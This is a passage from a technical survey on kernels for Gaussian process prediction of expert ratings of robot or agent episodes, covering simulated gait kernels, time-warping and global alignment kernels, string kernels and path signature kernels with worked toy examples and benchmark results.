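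However, Yang and colleagues put their average distance d into exp(−d²/2ℓ²), and squaring it removes the guarantee that the kernel is valid. Suppose four simulators differ only at two states. At each state, a simulator makes one of two predictions that are one unit apart, and the four simulators cover all the combinations. Then d is ½ between simulators that disagree at one state and 1 between those that disagree at both. If ℓ = 1 and the prior variance is 1, adding the scores of one pair that disagrees at both states and subtracting those of the other such pair gives a result with a variance of −0.63, which a valid kernel can't produce. With the unsquared kernel of Konyushkova and colleagues, this variance is never negative at any length-scale.

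*Lever* (2026) also describes policies by their behaviour on a fixed set of reference states, but predicts their returns with gradient-boosted decision trees instead of a Gaussian process. It ranks policies without new test runs, but the trees learn from a stored collection of policies with known returns, which someone with a dozen ratings wouldn't have.

### Gait kernels computed in simulation

If a simulator is available, we can run every candidate policy in it beforehand and base the kernel on how each one behaves. Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Bayesian Optimization Using Domain Knowledge on the ATRIAS Biped* to tune walking controllers for a two-legged robot that weighs about 64 kg and can't stand still on one leg. Bad settings make the robot fall, so each trial is slow and risks damage.

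One kernel compares controllers by a gait score based on measurements that physiotherapists use for human walking. Each step earns one point if the robot lifts its swinging leg enough, another if its centre of mass stays at about the same height from start to end, and another if its trunk keeps the same lean. The score adds the average speed to these points and multiplies the total over all steps by the fraction of the simulation that the robot completed before falling. Without this factor, a controller could collect points by taking many tiny steps and then toppling over. The kernel is a squared exponential on this score, so it is valid.

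Before the hardware experiments with a 5-parameter controller, the team computed gait scores for 20,000 settings in 3.5-second simulations. They then compared the gait kernel with a squared exponential kernel on the parameters.

| Controller | Random settings that walked | Gait kernel | Squared exponential on parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 parameters | 10 of 100 | Walked within 3 trials in 5 of 5 runs | Walked within 20 trials in 4 of 5 runs |
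| 9 parameters | 3 of 100 | Walked within 5 trials in 3 of 3 runs | Never walked in 10 trials, in 3 runs |

The gait kernel's success is unlikely to be luck, even with so few runs. At the rates in the table, random search would match its results about once in 700 attempts with five parameters and once in 350 with nine. The ordinary kernel's failure with nine parameters is weaker evidence, because random search would also find nothing in three runs of ten trials about 40 per cent of the time.

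Rai and colleagues considered the behaviour-based kernel impractical here because it would need trajectory data every time the search evaluated a new setting. Importance sampling avoids this for random policies, but not for deterministic controllers. With the gait kernel, the search only has to look up a number. Like other hand-chosen features, the gait score misses some differences. For example, a fast walk with a leaning trunk can get the same score as a slow, upright one. Rai and colleagues suggested giving each of the four measurements its own length-scale, but didn't test this.

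If the simulator is wrong, a controller that walks in simulation may fall on the real robot, and the kernel would then lower the predicted score of every other controller with a good simulated gait. To prevent this, Rai and colleagues fit a second Gaussian process to the difference between simulated and real gait scores, and add its prediction as another input to the kernel. A failure then mainly lowers the predicted scores of controllers with a similar expected mismatch. They tested the correction on a 50-parameter controller in simulation, where behavior over 7 seconds often didn't predict behavior over 30. The plain gait kernel found a walking controller within 20 trials in every run, and the corrected version reached the same best cost sooner.

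Rai, Antonova and colleagues (2018), in *Using Simulation to Improve Sample-Efficiency of Bayesian Optimization for Bipedal Robots*, also describe a version that doesn't need an expert on walking. They simulated about half a million controllers and recorded how long the robot walked with each one, how much energy it used, where its centre of mass was and how its torso leaned. They then trained a neural network to predict this summary from the controller's parameters, and the kernel compares the predicted summaries. The summaries don't depend on the cost function, so an engineer can change it without rerunning the simulations.

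## Comparing episodes by aligning them in time

When states included the step number, B's one-step pause removed most of its similarity to A. An expert who cares about the order of events but not their timing would want A and B to count as the same movement. Alignment methods allow this by letting one step of an episode match several steps of another.

### Dynamic time warping

Speech researchers introduced dynamic time warping around 1970 to compare words spoken at different speeds. An alignment of two episodes is a list of pairs of steps, one from each episode. The list starts with the two first steps and ends with the two last, and each new pair advances by one step in one episode or in both. Here, a pair's score is the absolute difference between its two positions. The warping distance is the smallest total score of any alignment.

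Two ten-step episodes have about 1.5 million alignments, but we don't have to try them all. Let M(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i steps of x with the first j steps of x′. Only three pairs can come just before (i, j), so

M(i, j) = |xᵢ − x′ⱼ| + min( M(i−1, j), M(i−1, j−1), M(i, j−1) )

with M(0, 0) = 0 and infinity everywhere else along the edges. For A and D this gives:

| | D at 0 | D at 1 | D at 0 |
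| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A at 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right entry is the distance, 2. It comes entirely from the last step, where A is at 2 and D is back at 0. The same calculation gives 4 for A and C. For A and B it gives 0, because A's first step can match both of B's steps at 0.

This distance still depends slightly on speed, contrary to a common claim, as Jain (2019) shows in *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant*. In the toy episodes, A and B are at distance 0, yet C is 4 away from A and 5 away from B, because B's extra step at 0 has to match something in C and adds to the distance. Jain collapses every run of repeated states into a single state before comparing, which turns B into A. In nearest-neighbour classification, this made practically no difference to the error rate and often saved a lot of computation.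 It only helps with exact repeats, so noisy sensor readings would need rounding first.

### Why the exponential of a warping distance fails

The obvious kernel is exp(−d/ℓ), where d is the warping distance. To see what goes wrong, take three short episodes that Marteau (2007), in *Time Warp Edit Distance with Stiffness Adjustment for Time Series Matching*, uses for a related purpose: (1), (1, 2) and (1, 2, 2). With ℓ = 1, their similarities are:

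| | (1) | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| (1, 2) | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is −0.028, so it isn't a valid covariance matrix. The last two episodes have a correlation of 1, so their scores should always move together, but their covariances with the first episode differ in the table. Changing the length-scale doesn't help, because the determinant is −(e^(−1/ℓ) − e^(−2/ℓ))², which is negative for every ℓ. The edit distance, by contrast, gave a valid matrix for its five episodes at short length-scales.

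Several papers argue that warping distance isn't guaranteed to give a valid kernel because it can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point can't be shorter than the direct route. *Faster Retrieval with a Two-Pass Dynamic-Time-Warping Lower Bound* (2008) found violations in 20 per cent of triples of random walks when the cost was the absolute difference, and none in white noise. The violations can't be the whole explanation, though, because squared straight-line distance also violates the inequality but is conditionally negative definite, so the exponential of its negative is a valid kernel.

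The fault can be hard to spot in data. Badiane, O'Reilly and Cunningham tested a squared version of this kernel on two datasets in *Kernel Methods for Time Series Classification and Regression*. The matrix for bone measurements passed the eigenvalue test. The matrix for recordings of people jumping had a smallest eigenvalue of −0.92 and a largest of 344.

### Summing over all alignments

Cuturi, Vert and colleagues (2006), in *A kernel for time series based on global alignments*, replace the minimum with a sum. Let κ be a kernel on single steps. The global alignment kernel multiplies κ along each alignment π and adds up the products:

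K(x, x′) = Σ_π Π κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), with the product over all pairs (i, j) in π

If κ is exp(−cost), each product is exp(−total cost). The cheapest alignment contributes most, but two episodes with many good alignments count as more similar than two with only one. The recursion hardly changes:

M(i, j) = κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ) × ( M(i−1, j) + M(i−1, j−1) + M(i, j−1) )

The recursion starts from M(0, 0) = 1, with zeros in the rest of the first row and column. Computation time grows with the product of the two episodes' lengths, as it does for dynamic time warping and the sum kernel.

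The proof of validity starts from a simpler kernel. Consider every way of stretching the two episodes by repeating steps. Whenever two stretched versions have the same length, multiply the values of some valid step kernel χ, smaller than 1, along them. The sum of these products is a valid kernel. Each pair of stretched versions follows one alignment and stays at each of its pairs for one or more steps, so a pair contributes

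χ + χ² + χ³ + … = χ / (1 − χ)

Setting χ = κ/(1 + κ) makes this equal to κ. The global alignment kernel is therefore valid whenever κ/(1 + κ) is positive semidefinite.

This condition turns out to be stricter than it looks. Cuturi and colleagues reported that the squared exponential meets it in practice, but Cuturi (2011), in *Fast Global Alignment Kernels*, gives a numerical example where it fails. The fix is to choose χ first. If k is a squared exponential, χ = k/2 is valid and never exceeds ½, and the matching step kernel is

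κ = k / (2 − k)

*Gaussian Process Modeling with Genotype x Environment Kernels for Wheat Performance Prediction* (2025) uses the alignment kernel without the fix, in a Gaussian process, to compare weather over six periods. It calls the kernel positive definite and gives squared distance as the typical cost, but the proof doesn't apply to that cost.

### Episodes that resemble only themselves

With κ = k/(2 − k) and a length-scale of 1, the alignment kernel is 3.9 between A and itself, 5.4 between A and B, and 14.7 between B and itself. B's prior variance would be almost four times A's, only because B is one step longer and so has more alignments. Cosine normalisation corrects this, and *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) describes it as standard practice. After normalisation, the similarity of A and B is 0.71, so the pause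 still has a small effect.

Even after normalising, the similarity between two different episodes can shrink quickly as they get longer. Suppose two robots stand still, one unit apart. Their normalised similarity is 0.44 if the episodes have one step, 0.03 if they have three and 0.000002 if they have ten. With a kernel like this, every episode is similar only to itself, so a Gaussian process would return the prior, 5.0 with a standard deviation of 3, for nearly every unrated episode.

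Cuturi and colleagues had this problem with recordings of spoken letters and took the logarithm of the kernel to bring its values back to a comparable size. The logarithm isn't guaranteed to be a valid kernel, so they had to shift the eigenvalues of the training matrix. This gave an error rate of 5.4 per cent on 2,291 test recordings, against 11.5 per cent for a kernel based on the single best alignment.

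For a Gaussian process, lengthening the step kernel's length-scale is safer because it keeps the guarantee. Cuturi suggests multiplying the typical distance between steps by the square root of the typical episode length, then trying length-scales from 0.2 to 5 times that product. With a multiple of 1, the two motionless robots have a similarity of 0.20 after ten steps and about 0.18 after a hundred. A longer length-scale works only if the episodes have similar lengths. At very long length-scales the kernel only counts alignments, and Cuturi finds that the normalised count becomes negligible once one episode is more than about twice as long as the other.

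A band on the allowed alignments saves time. The traditional band forbids pairing steps i and j if they are T or more apart, and allows all other pairs equally. But this is the same kind of rule as "covariance 9 if they end within one unit of each other", and it's invalid for the same reason. Cuturi's version lets the weight fall off gradually:

ω(i, j) = max(0, 1 − |i − j|/T)

The banded kernel uses the valid step kernel ωk/(2 − ωk). For 1,000-step episodes and T = 50, the number of updates falls from a million to about 98,000. In tests on five datasets, which included sign language, handwriting and road traffic, the banded kernel did about as well as the full one, and both compared well with kernels based on a single best alignment. However, the similarity is exactly zero if two episodes differ in length by T steps or more, so one long pause can make an episode look wholly unfamiliar.

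These tests were all classification tasks. In the regression test by Badiane and colleagues, which predicted bone age from 80-step series, the global alignment kernel clearly performed best. On the jumping recordings, which had 1,231 to 6,710 steps, they report that its values "explode to infinity". Their printed formula is missing a minus sign, which would be enough to cause this, but the correct formula can also overflow. For a robot that stands still, the unnormalised kernel exceeds the largest ordinary floating-point number once the episode reaches about 400 steps, so the program should store the kernel's logarithm instead.

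A much simpler method did best on the jumping recordings. It stretched every recording evenly to the same length and compared them step by step with a linear kernel. This method is a good baseline, though it corrects only for differences in overall speed and not for pauses in the middle.

The use closest to predicting an expert's ratings is in *Automatic Estimation of Self-Reported Pain by Trajectory Analysis in the Manifold* (2022), which predicts people's ratings of their own pain from videos of their faces. It uses the alignment kernel because the videos differ in length, but pairs it with support vector regression instead of a Gaussian process.

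### String kernels for actions and events

Some episodes are lists of symbols, such as button presses or the events in a robot's log. Two symbols are either the same or not, so we can count the sequences they share instead of adding up distances. Lodhi, Saunders and colleagues (2002), in *Text Classification using String Kernels*, count subsequences, which keep their order but may have gaps. For a subsequence u of n symbols, the feature is

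φ_u(x) = Σ λ^(span)

where the sum covers every occurrence of u in x, the span is the number of symbols from the first to the last, including any skipped, and λ is between 0 and 1. The kernel is the dot product of these features, so it needs no further proof. A recursion calculates it in time proportional to n times the product of the two lengths, without listing the features.

Take the logs "reach, grasp, lift" and "reach, slip, grasp, lift", with n = 2. They share three pairs.

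| Pair | First log | Second log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reach, grasp | λ² | λ³ |
| grasp, lift | λ² | λ² |
| reach, lift | λ³ | λ⁴ |

The dot product is λ⁴(1 + λ + λ³). The second log's three other pairs involve the slip and affect only the normalisation. With λ = ½, the normalised similarity is 0.57. Counting only adjacent pairs would give 0.41, because the slip separates "reach" from "grasp". The reversed log "lift, grasp, reach" shares no pair with the first, so their similarity is 0.

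String kernels also work on the toy episodes if we treat each position as a symbol. The table compares the predictions, made with the same prior and noise as before.

| Kernel | A–B | A–D | A–C | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exp(−warping distance), not valid in general | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7.7 (0.95) | 4.6 (2.98) |
| Global alignment, length-scale 1 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 6.9 (2.21) | 4.8 (2.99) |
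| String, n = 2, λ = ½ | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0 | 6.2 (1.47) | 3.0 (2.66) |

All three separate C from A and give C a score with high uncertainty, whereas the kernel on final position gave it 2.3 with low uncertainty. The string kernel gives C the lowest score because C and D both contain a move from 1 to 0. But it ignores that positions 1 and 2 are closer together than 0 and 2, which would be a serious loss with finely measured positions. Király and Oberhauser show that string kernels are a special case of a family built on path signatures, which can use the distances between positions.

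*BOSS* (Moss, Beck and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process with a string kernel to search for high-scoring strings. Its version of the kernel has one setting that discounts longer subsequences and another that discounts gaps, and the method refits both to the scores before every query. In the first tests, the goal was to find strings that contain a pattern as often as possible. The table gives average scores over 15 runs on a scale from 0 to 100, and "?" stands for any symbol.

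| Pattern to repeat | String kernel | Squared exponential on counts of adjacent symbols | Linear kernel on each position | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101, without overlaps | 98 | 76 | 64 | 60 |
| 10??1 | 98 | 64 | 64 | 56 |
| 101, with noise added to the count | 98 | 51 | 40 | 45 |
| 01??4, with five symbols | 67 | 35 | 33 | 29 |

The string kernel's lead is largest where the pattern has gaps or the scores are noisy, and both are likely with an expert's ratings. The genetic algorithm that proposed new strings contributed to part of its success. When Moss and colleagues picked from 10,000 random strings instead, the string kernel's score fell from 67 to 38 on the last task but stayed at 94 or more on the other three. The tests also favour string kernels, because the tasks' scores are simple functions of the patterns these kernels count.

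Another experiment is closer to choosing among recorded episodes. It searched for good molecules, written as strings, in a fixed collection of 250,000, considering only 100 random candidates at each step. The string kernel made the search efficient, but Gaussian processes on 56-number summaries from neural networks did not.

### When timing matters to the expert

Alignment is the wrong choice if hesitation or delay should lower the rating. In the user study in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), pauses made a robot seem less competent, confident and natural, and participants' comments suggested that it looked uncertain or seemed to be searching for something. People like them would probably rate B below A.

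The model can't learn this with a kernel that ignores the pause. Suppose the expert rates only these two episodes, giving A an 8 and B a 4. If their similarity is 1, the model predicts 5.9 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.69, and treats the four-point difference as noise. The same problem occurs when the task is to hold something still. The warping distance between holding a cup upright for one second and holding it for ten is 0, though the expert may have asked for ten.

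If order matters and speed matters somewhat, we can multiply the alignment kernel by a squared exponential on the number of steps. With a length-scale of one step, the similarity of A and B falls from 1 to 0.61, and the predictions become 7.5 for A and 4.4 for B. The total number of steps doesn't show where a delay happened. If an expert minds hesitation only right before a grasp, the second kernel should compare the time spent waiting there instead.

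## Comparing episodes with path signatures

A path signature describes a single episode as an infinite list of numbers that records how far the agent moved and in what order. The list has the same layout for every episode, however long, so the dot product of two lists is a valid kernel. Unlike an alignment kernel, it doesn't have to match the two episodes step by step. Signatures come from rough path theory, which studies differential equations driven by very irregular signals.

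### Iterated integrals

Join an episode's recorded states with straight lines to get a continuous path x(t), with one coordinate for each number in the state. Then pick any sequence of coordinates i₁, …, iₘ, with repeats allowed. The signature has one term for each such sequence:

S(i₁, …, iₘ) = ∫ … ∫ dx_{i₁}(t₁) ⋯ dx_{iₘ}(tₘ), over all times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₘ

Terms with m coordinates form level m, and level 0 is always the number 1.

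Level 1 of the signature is the path's displacement, its end minus its start. At level 2, S(a, b) adds up the movement in coordinate b, weighting each small change by how far coordinate a has moved from its start. Suppose a is how far a robot arm has reached and b is how far its gripper has closed, and both go from 0 to 1. If the arm reaches before the gripper closes, S(a, b) is 1 and S(b, a) is 0. If the gripper closes first, the values swap, and if both move together at the same pace, both values are ½. The displacement is (1, 1) in all three cases, so only level 2 shows whether the gripper closed too early.

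S(a, b) and S(b, a) add up to the product of the two displacements, so the new information is in their difference, which is twice the signed area between the path and the straight line from its start to its end. Király and Oberhauser compare the levels to the moments of a distribution. Level 1 is then an average change, and level 2 is like a covariance between an earlier change and a later one.

A path with only one coordinate has no ordering between coordinates to capture, so level m of its signature is Δᵐ/m!, where Δ is the displacement. Up to level 2, A and B both have the signature (1, 2, 2), C has (1, −2, 2) and D has (1, 0, 0). After cosine normalisation, the similarity is 1 for A and B, (1 − 4 + 4)/9 ≈ 0.11 for A and C, and 1/3 for A and D.

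### Start, speed and retraced steps

The integrals contain only movements, so the signature doesn't depend on the starting point, and (5, 6, 7) has the same signature as A. The signature doesn't depend on speed either, so B's pause has no effect on B's similarity to any other episode. Under dynamic time warping, the pause put B further from C than A was.

Signatures also ignore any stretch that the agent exactly retraces. D goes from 0 to 1 and straight back, so it has the same signature as an agent that never moved. *Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances* (Toth and Oberhauser, 2020) says that for real-world data we can ignore this case and assume that paths with equal signatures differ only in speed. That is reasonable for noisy recordings from many sensors, but an agent on a grid often retraces its steps exactly. Signatures vary continuously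 with the path, so a robot that almost retraces its steps has almost the same signature as one that never moved.

Toth and Oberhauser restore information about speed by adding time as a coordinate, which turns x(t) into (τt, x(t)). Time always increases, so the path can't retrace itself. The weight τ is a kernel setting that the optimiser can fit to the data. At τ = 0 the kernel does not depend on speed. They restore information about the starting point by beginning every path at zero, so that the jump to the first recorded state becomes part of the path. The added zero state is called a base point.

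The table shows how these additions affect the toy episodes at level 2. Time runs from 0 to 1 over each episode, τ = 1, and the prior and noise are unchanged.

| Additions | A–B | A–C | A–D | D–standing still | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 7.6 (0.94) | 4.1 (2.85) |
| Base point | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 7.6 (0.94) | 2.4 (0.94) |
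| Time | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 7.8 (1.02) | 3.5 (2.77) |
| Time and base point | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 7.6 (0.97) | 2.3 (1.54) |

Adding only a base point brings back the earlier problem with C. Displacement from zero equals final position, so C becomes identical to D and gets a low score with a small standard deviation. Adding time as well separates C and D slightly, and C's standard deviation rises to 1.54.

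With time but no base point, the model predicts 7.8 for B and 7.5 for A. The predicted score is a weighted sum of signature terms, and one of the largest weights is on S(time, position), which is high when the agent moves right late in the episode. D moved left late and got a 2, so the model predicts higher scores for late movement to the right. B's pause delays its movement, which raises its predicted score, though an expert who dislikes hesitation would disagree with ranking B above A.

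More data wouldn't easily correct this at level 2, because A and B are too similar. If the expert gave A an 8 and B a 4, the model would predict 6.1 for A and 5.8 for B. No value of τ brings their similarity below 0.98 when time runs from 0 to 1, or below 0.94 when it is counted in steps. Higher levels can separate them further, but it is simpler to multiply by a kernel on waiting time, as with alignment kernels.

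Signatures can handle the broken glass better than averages over visits. Suppose one coordinate records whether the glass is broken, and the robot otherwise stands still. If the glass breaks halfway through, the coordinate goes from 0 to 1 and stays there. With time included, the similarity to a clean run is 0.75, whether the episode has ten steps or a thousand. But if the coordinate instead records force, and the break shows up only as a one-step spike, the coordinate rises and falls straight back, and the similarity over 1,000 steps is 0.9999996. Replacing the force with its running total fixes this, because the total never comes back down.

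### Computing the kernel up to a chosen level

The signature of a path with d coordinates has dᵐ terms at level m. The surgical recordings that Zia and Essa used have 76 motion channels, so with time added, level 4 alone would have 35 million terms. But for small states, computing the terms directly is a good option. A position in the plane plus time gives 121 terms up to level 4, and the computation time grows linearly with the length of the episode.

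For larger states, Király and Oberhauser compute the dot product without listing the terms. Let Δ(i, j) be the dot product of the i-th movement of one episode and the j-th movement of the other. Up to level M, the kernel is

K = 1 + Σ Δ(i₁, j₁) [ 1 + Σ Δ(i₂, j₂) [ 1 + … ] ]

with M nested sums, where each inner sum covers only later steps of both episodes (i₂ > i₁ and j₂ > j₁). Running totals let a program compute each layer in one pass over a table of step pairs.

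The states enter only through dot products, so we can replace these with any valid kernel κ on states:

Δ(i, j) = κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ₊₁) − κ(xᵢ₊₁, yⱼ) − κ(xᵢ, yⱼ₊₁) + κ(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The states can then be images, graphs or anything else that has a kernel. The survey *The Signature Kernel* (2023) explains that this amounts to mapping the path into the feature space of κ and taking the signature there, which gives a much richer set of terms. It also changes what the kernel ignores. If κ is a squared exponential with length-scale 1, the similarity of A and (5, 6, 7) falls from 1 to 0.26, and nearly all of the remaining 0.26 comes from the constant at level 0. The kernel still can't distinguish D from a path that stays in place, because D retraces its steps in the feature space too.

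The nested formula leaves out products that use the same step twice, which the exact signature includes with smaller weights. In *A User's Guide to KSig*, Tóth, Dela Cruz and Oberhauser (2025) recommend starting with the nested version, which takes less computation and which they say often predicts as well as the exact one or better. KSig is their software package for computing signature kernels on graphics processors (GPUs). Without time, D's nested signature is (1, 0, −1), which differs from the signature for standing still, but nested values depend on how often the recorder takes a reading. A's level-2 term is 1 with three readings and 1.5 with five, whereas the exact value is 2 at any rate.

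### All levels at once

Salvi, Cass and colleagues (2020), in *The Signature Kernel is the solution of a Goursat PDE*, found a way to include every level. Let k(s, t) be the kernel between one path up to time s and another up to time t. Every signature term beyond level 0 consists of a shorter term followed by one more movement, so

k(s, t) = 1 + ∫₀ˢ ∫₀ᵗ k(u, v) (x′(u)·y′(v)) dv du

Differentiating with respect to s and then t gives a partial differential equation:

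∂²k/∂s∂t = (x′(s)·y′(t)) k, with k = 1 when s = 0 or t = 0

To solve it approximately, we fill in a table of step pairs:

k(i+1, j+1) = k(i+1, j) + k(i, j+1) − k(i, j) + ½ Δ(i, j) [ k(i+1, j) + k(i, j+1) ]

For A against itself, without time, every Δ is 1 and the table is:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After step 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| After step 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

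The exact value in the bottom right corner is 11.3. Splitting each step in half gives 10.4, and Salvi and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks by a factor of four with each further halving. They also advise rescaling paths so the largest value is about 1. If A runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2, the coarse table gives 2.20 and the exact value is 2.28.

Salvi and colleagues' paper is a better source for programming this recursion than the KSig guide, because the guide prints a minus sign in front of the ½, which would give A an impossible prior variance of −0.5.

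Including all levels changes the toy similarities only a little. Without time, the similarity between A and C goes from 0.11 to −0.04, and the similarity between A and D goes from 0.33 to 0.30.

### Running time and memory

Both methods fill a table with ℓ² cells for two episodes of ℓ steps. The amount of computation grows linearly with the state dimension and, for the truncated kernel, also with the number of levels. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), which uses signature kernels to measure how varied a robot dataset is, states that computation for the truncated kernel grows as a power of the dimension. That is true if every signature term is listed, but not if the kernel is computed with the recursion by Király and Oberhauser.

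The kernel matrix for n episodes needs about n²/2 tables. Scoring a new episode needs only one table for each rated episode and one for the new episode with itself. With 12 rated episodes and 5,000 unrated ones, each 1,000 steps long, that makes about 65,000 tables of a million cells each. Inverting the matrix for 12 ratings takes no noticeable time, and sparse approximations exist for thousands of ratings.

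A GPU can fill in a whole diagonal of the table at once, so with enough processors the running time grows only linearly with episode length. Memory use still grows quadratically. KSig reduces it by keeping only three diagonals of the solution, but still stores the values of Δ. *Scalable Signature Kernel Computations for Long Time Series* (2025) handles series of half a million points or more on a single GPU, with adjustable accuracy. *Numerical Schemes for Signature Kernels* (2025) replaces the simple recursion with power series and polynomial interpolation. *The Volterra signature* (2026) extends the equation to a system of equations for a more general kind of signature.

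### Scaling and normalisation

Multiplying a path by c multiplies level m of its signature by cᵐ. Salvi and colleagues cite a bound of Lᵐ/m! on the size of level m, where L is the length of the path. This bound eventually falls as m grows, but for long paths that takes many levels. For a straight movement of 10 units, level 1 has size 10 and level 10 has size 2,756. Level 2 can already be much larger than level 1. *Explorative Imitation Learning* (2024), which uses signatures to summarise trajectories for an imitation learner, gives an example with displacements of 9 and 189, where the largest level-2 term is 17,860.5.

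An untruncated kernel on unscaled paths has two problems. The first is that prior variances can differ greatly. For example, a one-dimensional episode that ends five units from its start has over 1,200 times the variance of one that ends one unit away. Cosine normalisation fixes this but not the second problem, which is that a long episode can have almost no similarity to any other, as with alignment kernels. Two straight movements of equal length, 30 degrees apart, have a normalised similarity of 0.91 if they are one unit long, 0.26 at ten units and about one in a million at a hundred. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres could therefore ruin a useful kernel.

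The remedy is to rescale the coordinates before computing anything. *SigGPDE* (Lemercier, Salvi and colleagues, 2021) uses automatic relevance determination, which gives each coordinate its own scale. Toth and Oberhauser also give each signature level its own variance, so fitting can reduce the weight of levels that don't help.

KSig can normalise each level separately if the kernel is truncated. The partial differential equation gives only the sum of the levels, so KSig can then normalise only the total. For the toy episodes with time included, normalising the total gives similarities of 0.02 for A and C and 0.39 for A and D, while normalising each level and averaging gives 0.25 and 0.52. Without time, D can't be normalised level by level because its levels 1 and 2 are zero.

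This leaves a user with many settings and few ratings. Tóth and colleagues suggest that newcomers tune only the kernel on states and the number of levels. They sometimes start the length-scale of a squared exponential kernel at the median distance between data points, though they note that no theory supports this for signature kernels.

### Gaussian process benchmarks

Most tests of signature kernels involve classifying recordings, such as identifying which digit someone wrote. Toth and Oberhauser ran the main Gaussian process benchmark on 16 multivariate datasets of this kind. Their basic model used signatures up to level 4 with a squared exponential kernel on states. Two variants passed each recording through a recurrent neural network (an LSTM or a GRU) before taking the signature. The baselines were a convolutional kernel, which compares short windows of the recordings, and squared exponential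 kernels on the output of the same two network types.

The table gives each model's average rank among the six, where 1 is best. Predictive likelihood measures the probability a model assigns to the correct class, so it penalises confident mistakes.

| Gaussian process model | Likelihood, under 300 examples | Accuracy, under 300 examples | Likelihood, all datasets | Accuracy, all datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
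| Signature | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.44 | 2.88 |
| Signature after LSTM | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.63 | 2.69 |
| Signature after GRU | 2.90 | 3.10 | 3.06 | 3.25 |
| Convolutional kernel | 4.40 | 3.60 | 4.00 | 3.69 |
| Squared exponential after GRU | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.13 | 4.28 |
| Squared exponential after LSTM | 4.70 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 4.22 |

The plain signature model did best on the ten datasets with fewer than 300 training examples, which is encouraging for anyone with few ratings. Its lead was larger in likelihood than in accuracy, so its probabilities were also more trustworthy. The signature models did at least moderately well on every dataset, while each baseline did very badly on some. The best classifiers other than Gaussian processes were slightly more accurate overall. None of the Gaussian process baselines used an alignment or string kernel, so the benchmark doesn't show whether signatures beat those.

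Lemercier and colleagues combined the untruncated kernel with a new sparse approximation and compared the combination with two versions of Toth and Oberhauser's model. The pen strokes have 8 steps. The whale recordings have 30 steps and 29 channels, and the task is to tell whale calls from noise. A lower negative log-likelihood is better.

| Data and model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Seconds per training iteration |
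| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen strokes, untruncated | 97.7% | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Pen strokes, truncated (tensors) | 96.7% | 0.115 | 0.036 |
| Pen strokes, truncated (sequences) | 97.4% | 0.096 | 0.186 |
| Whale calls, untruncated | 86.8% | 0.382 | 0.008 |
| Whale calls, truncated (tensors) | 87.7% | 0.357 | 0.048 |
| Whale calls, truncated (sequences) | 87.0% | 0.367 | 0.438 |

The untruncated model was faster each time, but slightly worse on the whale calls. Because the sparse approximations also differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra levels. On a million satellite recordings, the untruncated model did worse than the tensor version when the approximation used few terms, and better once it used enough.

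*New directions in the applications of rough path theory* (2023) compares several kernels for classification without Gaussian processes. The untruncated signature kernel beat the truncated one on every dataset and was among the top two methods on all but two datasets. One exception was FingerMovements, a set of brain recordings divided into two classes. The KSig guide reports 60 per cent accuracy on it with a truncated kernel and nearly default settings, against 56 per cent for the best method in an earlier benchmark. The test set has 100 recordings, so the difference is four recordings.

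Lemercier and colleagues also trained a model to predict rain in the next hour from six hours of weather data. They could list the signature terms that mattered most to the prediction. One was a change in moisture, then in humidity, then in moisture again. A similar list for rated episodes would let an expert check whether the model had learned the right patterns.

Signature kernels are also used for forecasting. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (Tóth, 2024) describes a Gaussian process for this purpose that gives less and less weight to steps as they get older.

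### Predicting a number from a path

Predicting a rating is a regression problem, and these benchmarks don't test regression. If each path includes time as a coordinate, a weighted sum of signature terms can approximate any continuous function on a suitably bounded set of paths with a common starting point. But this result doesn't establish how many ratings are needed to find the weights.

Bayer and Kellermann (2026), in *Statistical guarantees for signature kernel ridge regression*, study ridge regression, which gives the same predictions as the mean of a Gaussian process. If the kernel can represent the true score, the expected squared error above the unavoidable noise shrinks like 1/√N with N ratings. Halving the typical error, which is the square root of this quantity, therefore takes 16 times as many ratings. If the kernel can't represent the score exactly, they still prove convergence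 under further conditions, but without a rate.

Scaling also causes problems in the theory. For a path that wanders at random, the unnormalised kernel takes extreme values so often that the usual proof fails, and Bayer and Kellermann have to use a weaker inequality. They also study a "robust" signature, which shrinks each path just enough to keep the kernel below a fixed bound and so removes the need for assumptions about extreme values. However, the conditions of their theorem imply that, at 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee applies only from about 4,400 ratings upwards, so it does not cover someone with a dozen.

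In simulations with 16 to 512 training paths, the error fell roughly as the theory predicts. Bayer and Kellermann also tested real regression problems from a public collection, after adding time and a zero starting point to every series. The untruncated kernel performed well on a dataset with 24 dimensions, for which they could list signature terms only up to level 2. They did not test this kernel on the five datasets with series of 200 steps or more, because the computation would have taken too long. Many robot episodes have more than 200 steps.

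### Rewards, returns and human ratings

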